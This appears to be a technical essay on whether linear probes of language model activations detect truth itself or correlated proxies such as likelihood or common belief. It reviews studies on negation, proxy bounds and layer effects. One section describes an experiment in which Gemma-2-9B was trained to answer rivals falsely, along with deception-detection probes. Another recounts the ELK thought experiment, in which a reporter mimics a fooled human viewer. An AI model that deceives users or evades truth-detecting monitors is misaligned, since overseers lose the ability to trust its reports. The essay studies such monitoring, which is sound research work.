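A probe can decode whether a statement is true even if the model hasn't computed this. Suppose a model reads statements that place a city in a country, and its activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the city is in Europe and −1 if it is in Asia, and the second gives the country's continent in the same way. If every false statement puts its city on the wrong continent, a statement is true exactly when the two numbers multiply to 1, so a probe that multiplies them will always be right. But the model has only recorded the two continents, and it is the probe that compares them.

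A linear probe cannot multiply its inputs together, so its success is better evidence that the comparison took place inside the model. But the model may instead have computed something that correlates with truth, such as how likely the sentence is.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Yetman points out that carrying information is easy, because almost everything correlates with almost everything else. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a driver navigating by the map doesn't use that information. Belinkov describes a similar result for language models. Researchers trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

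*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) also provides direct evidence from a truth probe. It examined a probe developed by Bürger and colleagues, applied to the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large fixed set. The features that lined up best with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features in both groups flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large set found only in the probe's group.

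*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the broader category to which a concept belongs. In Qwen3 14B, linear methods often recovered the category reasonably well, but the directions they found only weakly affected which words the model predicted.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between decoding and use with an uncle who gives stock tips. Someone who is rewarded for accurate forecasts relies entirely on the uncle's tips, which are always wrong. The forecaster reverses every tip and is always right. The tips therefore carry perfect information about whether each stock will rise or fall, a full bit per stock if the two outcomes are equally common. But the uncle believes the opposite of each forecast and buys stocks accordingly.

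The probe is in the same position as the forecaster. It is trained to match the labels, so it learns whatever correction improves the match. If true statements lay on the negative side of some direction, for example, logistic regression would reverse the direction's sign. That correction is made in the probe, not the language model, whose later layers may process the same activations quite differently. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the uncle case meets Harding's Information criterion but fails another, Use, which requires that the system use the information for its task. Testing for use requires changing the activations and observing the output.

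The uncle example shows that even 100% accuracy would not establish how the model itself interprets the information. It doesn't show that truth probes usually go wrong in this way. An uncle who is wrong every time is a strange case, since he must be as sensitive to the market as someone who is always right.

### When the score is low

Belinkov quotes early probing studies that took low accuracy as a sign that a model does not represent a property. The mutual-information bound does not support this inference, because it falls to zero at 50% accuracy, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of information. Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude from their proof that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information.

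The probe may have the wrong form. In the example with two continents, suppose all four combinations of city and country are equally common. The true statements have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction. A straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. A probe that multiplies the two numbers reaches 100%, because the product is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a real case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages.

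The researcher may also have probed the wrong token position. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained two similar probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, one using the activations at every token and the other using only the last token. The all-token probe did better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. They take this as support for their view that the signal often appears before the last token, but the all-token probe also went through extra training stages, so position may not explain the whole difference.

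Accuracy can understate how well a probe reads a model's own classification of statements as true or false, because the labels record whether the statements are actually true. Suppose the model misclassifies 20% of the statements in a test. A probe that read the model's classifications perfectly would score 80%, and a researcher might mistake the model's errors for the probe's.

A low score counts against narrower claims. If a linear probe with plenty of training data fails at one layer, probably no single direction there separates true statements of the kind tested from false ones. If linear probes fail at every layer and token, on facts that the model reliably states when asked, that is good evidence that the model does not represent the truth of those statements linearly. The activations would still contain the information, as the text does, but extracting it would take more than a linear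 probe.

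## Why a high score cannot rule out a proxy

Suppose the city probe's 95% has no sampling error, so that it equals the probe's population accuracy, the share it would get right across all the statements the researcher could have drawn from the same source. The probe could still be reading either truth or a proxy that agrees with truth on nearly all of those statements.

### How far the two error rates can differ

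One possible proxy is likelihood, where a statement counts as likely if the model gives its text a probability above some cut-off. Every statement then has two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether it is likely. Because the probe has only two possible answers, its answer matches both labels or neither when the labels agree, and exactly one when they disagree.

If truth and the proxy agree on every statement, a classifier has the same error rate whether it is scored against truth or against the proxy. This holds for a linear probe and a large neural network, and at 100% accuracy as well as 95%.

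If the labels sometimes disagree, let $d$ be the share of discordant statements, those on which truth and the proxy give different answers. Let $a$ be the share of the discordant statements on which the probe matches truth. All other statements contribute equally to both error rates, so they cancel out of the difference:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{proxy}} - \varepsilon_{\text{truth}} = da - d(1-a) = d(2a-1)$$

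Since $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the two error rates differ by at most $d$.

Suppose truth and likelihood disagree on 3% of the city statements. The probe matches truth on 95% of the statements, so it matches likelihood on between 92% and 98%. The table shows both extremes for 1,000 statements, of which 30 are discordant.

| | Probe matches truth on every discordant statement | Probe matches likelihood on every discordant statement |
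|---|---|---|
| Correct where the labels agree | 920 of 970 | 950 of 970 |
| Correct where they disagree | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement with likelihood | 92% | 98% |

The accuracy is the same whether the probe gets all of the discordant statements right or all of them wrong.

A high score does rule out poor proxies. If some property disagreed with truth on 20% of the statements, the probe could match it on at most 85% of them, so the probe could not be reading that property well. A score above 97% would also be some evidence against likelihood. At 99%, the probe could be wrong on at most 10 of the 30 statements where likelihood and truth disagree, and at 100% on none. But no score is evidence against a proxy that always agrees with truth on statements of this kind. Researchers can also measure $d$ only for proxies that someone has thought of.

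### More data from the same source

Testing a probe on more held-out examples gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy. Finding out what the probe reads is a problem of identification rather than estimation, because it depends on whether data of the same kind could settle the question at all, even in unlimited amounts.

With 300 test statements, the confidence interval for the city probe's accuracy ran from about 92% to 97%. With 30,000, it would run from 94.7% to 95.2% if the errors were independent. The probe's agreement with likelihood could still be anywhere from about 92% to 98%, because truth and likelihood disagree on 3% of the statements, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

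More training data doesn't help separate truth from likelihood if the labels "true" and "likely" agree on every example. The same algorithm would return the same probe from either set of labels, whether there were 700 examples or seven million.

When the truth and proxy labels sometimes disagree, a larger sample does contain more statements on which they differ, about 900 in 30,000 instead of about 9 in 300. Scoring the probe on those statements alone would be informative, but the researcher would have to name the proxy and measure it for each statement. Overall accuracy mixes those 900 statements with 29,100 on which the labels agree, and these can't show which label the probe tracks.

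Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to a well-known one in image recognition. If every training picture of a cow shows grass and every picture of a camel shows sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand instead of cows from camels. It will still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection, because they have the same backgrounds, but it may mislabel a cow on sand.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do without ever seeing the thing it is supposed to detect. They worked with an image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object, such as horses. Their procedure was as follows:

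1. Train a standard probe on the network's activations for 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a new probe to separate those 50 pictures from other pictures without a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, half of which do contain a horse.

The standard probes averaged 81% across all objects, and the probes trained without the object averaged 74%. The two probes for each object also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. For comparison, the similarity between the standard probes for a sink and a toilet was 0.44.

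Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the object. Some of the similarity between the two probes may come from the procedure, since the researchers used the standard probe to choose the other probe's training pictures. A score of 81% is also well below what truth probes reach on simple facts. The experiment still shows that a probe can get most of its usual score from accompanying features.

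### Why truth is a hard case

A researcher who suspects that a probe trained to detect horses is detecting meadows instead can test it on a photo of a horse indoors. Separating truth from its proxies is harder, because the test statements need agreed labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this requirement excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" and "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." The true statements that remain are settled, checkable facts, so they share properties other than truth that a probe could detect instead.

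Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could have detected instead of truth and still scored about as well on the datasets they used. The table groups these properties by how they can differ from truth.

| Form of the property | Examples | Where it differs from truth |
|---|---|---|
| True and something else | Contains no negation; is in the style of Wikipedia; is easy to verify online; is verifiable; is socially acceptable to assert; is commonly believed | True statements that lack the extra feature |
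| True or something else | Appears in textbooks; is believed by most Westerners; is ambiguous | Untrue statements that have the extra feature |
| Accepted by someone | Accepted by the scientific community; believed by a particular person | Errors the party accepts, and truths it does not |

Some of these proxies are easy to test for. For example, adding sentences with "not" to the dataset separates truth from "true and contains no negation". Obscure facts help separate truth from "true and commonly believed", as long as the model has learned them.

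Other properties are harder to rule out, because nobody can reliably label the statements that would separate them from truth. "True and verifiable" differs from truth only on true statements that no one can verify. The Milky Way may have an even number of stars, for example, but nobody can label that claim reliably. "Accepted by the scientific community" is nearly as hard to rule out, because a researcher would have to know that the present consensus is wrong about a statement to label it differently. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that refining the data can remove some of these alternatives, but that removing all of them would make reliable labelling impossible.

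This matters because researchers want to use probes on statements whose truth they don't know, as well as on settled facts. A probe for truth and a probe for common belief could perform identically on statements about cities but classify statements about the minimum wage differently.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. Its developers train an attached network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can supply correct training answers only for scenes that people fully understand. The reporter could learn to report what the prediction system has worked out about the diamond, or it could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both kinds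 of reporter answer every training question correctly, so no measure of performance on those questions can distinguish them. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera well enough to fool the viewer, which is the case the developers care about.

Labelling errors can make a proxy score higher than truth. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are popular misconceptions labelled "true", and that common belief otherwise matches the truth. A probe that read common belief perfectly would score 100%, while one that read truth perfectly would score 99%, so training would favour common belief. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the reporter that imitates a human viewer, because it reproduces the human's mistakes.

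Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned features that correlate with the truth label. The truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) generalize well to other datasets, but the paper lists as a limitation that they may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. It does offer evidence against one alternative, since a probe trained to detect falsehoods that people of a past era believed had a direction nearly at right angles to the truth probe's.

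Yetman thinks the worry is legitimate but should not count for too much. A probe that detects a proxy still shows that the activations indirectly carry information about truth, and the proxy's correlation with truth is not always an accident of the dataset. Yetman compares this indirect information to activity in the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects.

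People learn about objects from patterns of light, which is a good reason not to dismiss a probe just because it may read a proxy. But those patterns are informative because their connection to objects holds in most situations that people encounter. A proxy for truth is likewise useful only as far as its connection to truth holds, and held-out accuracy measures that connection only for statements like those in training.

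### An experiment with an ally and a rival

In most datasets, researchers cannot vary truth and its proxies independently. Jayabahu built a game in which they can. On every trial, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and the opposite if the user is a rival. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial. On one trial, for example, L means 0 and K means 1.

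| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the task prescribes | K | L |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two candidate labels agree on all the training data. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials could therefore have learned either label. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposites, so the two interpretations of the probe make opposite predictions.

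As a result, the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must sum to one. Both compare the same pairs of trials, and each pair has one trial with secret bit 1 and one with secret bit 0. The trial that should score higher for truth should score lower for the prescribed answer, so any pair ranked correctly for truth is ranked wrongly for the prescribed answer. A tie counts as half for both. For example, a truth AUROC of 0.1 is the same result as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9. Jayabahu confirmed the sum across 751 combinations of experimental setting and layer, but this only checks the code, because the sum follows from the labels alone.

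In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Final-layer probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs. As probes for the prescribed answer, they therefore averaged 0.994. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for truth in all three runs. In four other reward-trained models, the ally-only probes scored 0.000 to 0.056 for truth, and the mixed probes scored 1.000.

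Perfect aliasing doesn't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was. Their ally-only probes were trained on labels with the same ambiguity, but had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

An experiment with instructions instead of rewards shows most directly why a held-out score is not enough. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, froze it, and tested it on the other fourteen wordings. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted a probe on ally trials for each wording. Under one wording, the frozen and refitted probes both had 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials, but they ranked the same rival trials in nearly opposite orders. On those rival trials, the frozen probe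 had an AUROC for truth of 0.986 and the refitted probe had 0.080.

Across all fourteen wordings, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. But freezing a probe is not always better. Jayabahu applied probes from the main task, unchanged, to a task where the model had to work out the bit. For one model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

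The mixed probes trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350, and only the mixed probes had labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The scores of 1.000 show that the secret bit was still decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The prompt also states the bit, so even a mixed probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a judgement of truth. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe's accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But no model that had to infer the bit also deceived rivals reliably, so the most striking result applies only to stated bits.

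When a model answers every trial as the task prescribes, the prescribed answer and the model's own answer have the same label, so the results cannot show which of the two the ally-only probes tracked.

Partial aliasing is also common in research on deception. Some probes learn to tell activations under an honest instruction from activations under a deceptive one, in the hope of detecting lies. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, "told to lie" and "lied" agree at the rate

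$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - r_{\text{honest}}) + r_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where each $r$ is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. One Llama model lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials and $d$ was 21.5%. A researcher can calculate this without fitting a probe. The rate also shows how large a test must be to contain enough discordant trials. If 25 is the minimum, an agreement of 95% requires about 500 trials, and 99% requires about 2,500. If the agreement is 100%, no number of trials will be enough.

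### Would a simple probe prefer truth?

Someone might accept all this and still expect a simple probe to find truth. Many of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list combine truth with something else. A language model may benefit from representing whether a statement is true, but gain little from representing whether it is both true and in the style of Wikipedia. A linear probe works best with information that the model already represents along a direction, so on this view it should find truth rather than one of these combinations.

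This is a reasonable argument against the more contrived proxies. It is much weaker against likelihood, which a model needs to predict text, or against what people commonly believe. In those cases, whether the probe learns truth or the proxy depends on what is simple for a linear probe, which has little to do with how simple a concept is to describe.

Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. The first is $u$ for true statements and $-u$ for false ones. The second is $v$ for likely statements and $-v$ for unlikely ones. In the training data, truth and likelihood always agree, so every activation is either $(u, v)$ or $(-u, -v)$. The difference of means then points along $(u, v)$. So does logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, because this direction separates the groups with the smallest weights. A true but unlikely statement has the activation $(u, -v)$, and its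 score is proportional to

$$u \cdot u + v \cdot (-v) = u^2 - v^2$$

The probe labels the statement "true" if $u$ is larger and "false" if $v$ is larger. Its label follows whichever property changes the activations more.

How strongly a model represents a property need not reflect how well it computes that property. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features learned first end up with stronger representations.

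If likelihood had ten times the variance of truth, $v^2$ would be ten times $u^2$ in the example, and the probe would follow likelihood on every discordant statement. The probe would follow truth if truth had the greater variance. The experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe used artificial features, so it cannot show whether truth or likelihood has the greater variance in a language model. But it shows that a model can compute a property perfectly while representing it much more weakly than another.

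A proxy can influence a probe even when truth alone separates all the training statements. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Unpenalized logistic regression approaches the same solution when the classes are separable and training continues long enough. The proof requires only that the proxy predict the labels of the examples closest to the boundary a probe would draw using truth alone.

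For example, suppose true statements have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and false ones have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number depends only on truth, and the second number depends only on likelihood. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, with the nearest ones 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, with scores of 2 for the true statements and −2 for the false ones, but every activation is 1.41 units from its boundary. The max-margin probe therefore gives truth and likelihood equal weight. It would misclassify a true but very unlikely statement with activation (1, −3) as false.

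The probe classifies all four statements in this example correctly, including the two discordant ones, so it cannot be tracking likelihood alone. But even with this perfect score, it may still track a mixture of truth and likelihood, and fail on statements where likelihood differs more strongly from truth.

A real probe is even less constrained, because it usually has far more weights than training examples. Many directions can therefore fit the labels perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that different optimization methods produced noticeably different directions in this setting.

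Christiano and colleagues considered whether penalizing complexity could help with larger probes, such as the reporter in their thought experiment. Translating the prediction system's own information seems simpler than simulating a human viewer. But the translation could become more complicated as the prediction system grew, while the simulation would stay about as complicated as a human's understanding of the scene. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour the simulation. They were looking for a method that works in every possible case, and this counterexample shows that penalizing complexity is not guaranteed to work. It does not show that the penalty usually fails.

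Jayabahu's results give the simplicity argument some support. In several models, the final-layer ally-only probe reversed the truth, but probes fitted the same way at earlier layers had AUROCs for truth of 1.000 on rival trials. In one Gemma run, the AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer. Simple probes trained on identical labels therefore followed truth at some layers and the prescribed answer at others. Without the rival trials, those labels could not have shown where the change happened.

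## Negated statements as a test

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves nearly all its words in place. A probe that detects truth should reverse its output too. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained few negations, so high held-out accuracy on them could not show whether a probe would do this.

### The test on LLaMA 30b

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30b. They used the six original collections of statements and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. Each probe was a small neural network that read the activation at a statement's last word in one of three late layers. For each subject and layer, they kept the most accurate of ten probes, which probably raised the scores a little.

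They first tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Probes trained without science facts still labelled 81% to 83% of them correctly. Then they negated some of the science facts and some of the statements about companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false.

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
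|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated science facts | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated science facts, after training on negated company statements | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| Companies | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Negated company statements | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| Negated company statements, after training on negated science facts | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5. On the science facts, the original probes scored lower than that at all three layers. The result for companies is less clear, because guessing on 550 negated statements would often score between 0.46 and 0.54, and only the score of 0.431 is plainly below that range.

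The training data for the retrained probes included negations from the other subject and the affirmative version of every test statement. A probe might have trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true" and still have mislabelled "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Unfamiliar facts therefore can't explain the poor scores.

### Why a score below chance matters

Accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if "not" had destroyed the signal that the probe relied on, or if the probe had labelled every negated statement "false". To score reliably lower, a probe must still separate true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. As Jayabahu points out, a very low score is therefore a sign that the probe's output carries information.

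Negated statements help to narrow down the proxy. One of the eleven properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list is "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked this property would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%, which doesn't fit the results for science facts. A better candidate is a property that stays the same when "not" is added. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association". For example, Beijing and China are as closely associated in "The city of Beijing is not in China" as in "The city of Beijing is in China".

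A probe that read only such a property would give a statement and its negation the same label. Its accuracy on the negations would then be one minus its accuracy on the originals, or about 18% for the science facts. The actual scores were about twice as high. Suppose the probe keeps its label for a share $k$ of the statements when "not" is added, and that this has nothing to do with whether the original label was right. If $a$ is its accuracy on the originals, its accuracy on the negations is

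$$a_{\text{neg}} = k(1-a) + (1-k)a$$

At the fourth layer from the end, the accuracies of 0.821 and 0.373 give a $k$ of about 0.70. So the probe changed its label for roughly 30% of the statements when they were negated, and it was probably reading a mixture of features.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general conditions. This conclusion about the probes is sound, but it leaves open whether LLaMA 30b represents truth somewhere in its activations. The probes were trained on affirmative statements, where a feature that ignores "not" can predict the labels as well as truth does.

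### Two directions and how to separate them

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the reversal and a way to repair it. They worked mainly with an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, reading the full stop at layer 12. Their statements covered six subjects, and each subject had an affirmative collection and a negated one. They approximated the activation of every statement as

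$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's collection, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector $t_P$ depends on polarity. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it, while among negated statements the false ones do.

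Among affirmative statements, $p$ is always 1, so truth moves the activation along $t_A = t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements it moves the activation along $t_N = t_G - t_P$. A researcher who has only affirmative statements sees only the sum and cannot split it into its parts. With both kinds, the split is easy:

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the average activation is zero, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2). The table gives the scores from two difference-of-means probes.

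| Statement | Activation | Score after training on affirmatives | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmatives has the direction (2, 4). It classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. When the training data include both kinds in equal numbers, the polarity-dependent part cancels out of the averages and leaves the direction (2, 0).

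Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by least squares, choosing the vectors that minimize the squared errors of the approximation. They used equal numbers of statements from each collection and left one subject out for testing. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-dependent direction classified affirmative statements well but misclassified nearly every negated one. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

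They then built a classifier around the general direction. It also estimates whether a statement is affirmative or negated, because the best boundary differs slightly between the two, and corrects for the statement's length. On subjects absent from training, it averaged 93.9% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced mixture averaged 94.5%, so the improvement on new subjects came from the balanced training data, not the special classifier.

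The linear probe's accuracy of about 94% on both kinds of statement suggests that the model has already combined something like association with the negation by layer 12. Someone who knows whether the city and country belong together, and whether the sentence contains "not", can work out whether it is true. But a linear probe cannot do so from those two signals alone, because the answer depends on their product. It failed in the example with two continents for the same reason.

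Levinstein and Herrmann also trained on both kinds of statement, yet reached only 0.53 to 0.60 accuracy on negated science facts. Part of the difference may be due to their training data, which had about 16,000 affirmative statements from seven collections but only 550 negated ones. A probe could have mislabelled all 550 and still fitted 97% of the data. Their result is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA 30b had no general truth direction.

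### The probe, the model or the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that simple probes are good enough and that the inconsistency lies in weaker language models. To test this, they applied the same four kinds of probe to eight Llama models, from Llama-2-7B to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The probes were logistic regression, difference of means, a support vector machine (another linear method) and a small neural network. For each of the six subjects, they trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5.

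| Models | Subjects passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

The choice among the four probes made hardly any difference from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards. This supports the claim that the model matters more than the type of classifier. Bao and colleagues left out the two-direction classifier, partly because they expected it to have little advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions are closer together.

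The pass mark is low enough, though, that an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones only 55% of the time is too unreliable to use. The table is better evidence that probes stop reversing as models improve than that they become reliable on negations.

The two accounts are easier to compare after multiplying the affirmative direction by the negated one:

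$$t_A \cdot t_N = (t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If the polarity-dependent direction is longer, the dot product of $t_A$ and $t_N$ is negative, and a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmatives tends to label true negations false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, $t_A$ and $t_N$ are at right angles and the probe cannot separate true negations from false ones. If the general direction is longer, the probe also works on negations. On this reading, Bao and colleagues found that the general direction tends to be relatively stronger in more capable models. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar with statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both.

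The balance between the polarity-dependent and general directions also changes across layers within a single model. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmatives, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked well on both. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction structure as a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues observed because they analysed layer 12.

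Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model, the one where true and false statements separated most clearly. A model that failed there might have passed if tested a few layers later, so a failed test is less reliable evidence that the model is weak.

A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can reverse on negations even when the model has a good general truth direction. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmatives and 0.079 on negations, a bad failure by the standard that Bao and colleagues set. The general direction, estimated from both kinds of statement at the same layer, reached 0.954 on the negations. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, as the equation predicts when the polarity-dependent part is longer.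 These results come from one model, which is enough to show that this can happen.

The two-direction account best explains why scores fall below chance and why balanced training corrects this. Differences between models and layers explain why some probes didn't need balanced training. The two explanations are compatible, and Bao and colleagues' results don't change the fact that the original probes gave the wrong answers.

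None of them fully accounts for the failure on LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann read only late layers, where the Llama-3.1-8B results suggest probes should succeed, and their model was larger than the 13B models that passed on four subjects. They also read the last word instead of the full stop, and used less uniform statements. No later paper reran the experiment on LLaMA 30b while changing one of these things at a time, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

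If a probe scored 95% on affirmative city statements but its score reversed on negated ones, that would be enough to withdraw the claim that the probe detects truth in general, but not to conclude that the model has no representation of truth. Testing that conclusion would require at least retraining on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, trying several layers, and scoring the new probes on cities absent from training.

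### What negation cannot separate

Suppose the retrained probe passes. Negation can expose a proxy only if the proxy responds to "not" differently from truth, and many do not.

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | City and country closely associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Beijing is in China. | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Beijing is in Peru. | no | no | no |
| The city of Beijing is not in China. | no | no | yes |
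| The city of Beijing is not in Peru. | yes | yes | no |

A probe for close association gets the last two statements wrong, but a probe for common belief gets all four right and would do the same for any number of negated statements about well-known facts. Only one of the eleven rival properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list mentions negation. Marks and Tegmark also trained on negated statements, and they acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Bao and colleagues think that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. Negated statements do help separate truth from likely text, since "not in China" can be a likely but false continuation.

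Properties tied to one subject can also survive the negation test. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions from the activations for city statements, and a new probe trained on what was left could still separate true city statements from false ones. They infer that the activations contain features that correlate with truth only within a subject, and they balanced their training data across subjects to keep such features out of the general direction. Adding negations to the city statements without adding other subjects does not provide this safeguard.

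Finally, these datasets form negations mostly by inserting "not". A model could represent whether the two names in a statement belong together, and flip that value whenever "not" appears. This signal would match truth on every statement in the table, but it could fail on a sentence that denies something in other words. Bürger and colleagues partially checked for this by testing their classifier on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from its training data. Its average accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. Both are well above chance but far below the 94% that the two methods reached on new subjects with familiar sentence forms.

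## Tests in which truth disagrees with likelihood, context or instructions

To test a probe against a proxy that negation cannot expose, a researcher needs other statements on which truth and that proxy disagree. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the proxy precisely enough to label any statement with it. "Likely text", for example, could mean text whose log probability is above a chosen cut-off.
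2. Measure how often the proxy agrees with truth on the training data. If they often disagree there, the proxy cannot explain a high held-out score.
3. Build discordant statements of both kinds, such as true but unlikely ones and false but likely ones.
4. Score the probe on those statements alone, without refitting it.

The test needs false but likely statements as well as true but unlikely ones, because a probe that labelled everything "true" would get all the true ones right. As on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, an AUROC near 1 on these statements is evidence that the probe tracks truth, while one near 0 is evidence that it tracks the proxy. A score near 0.5 could mean that the probe responds to neither, or to both about equally.

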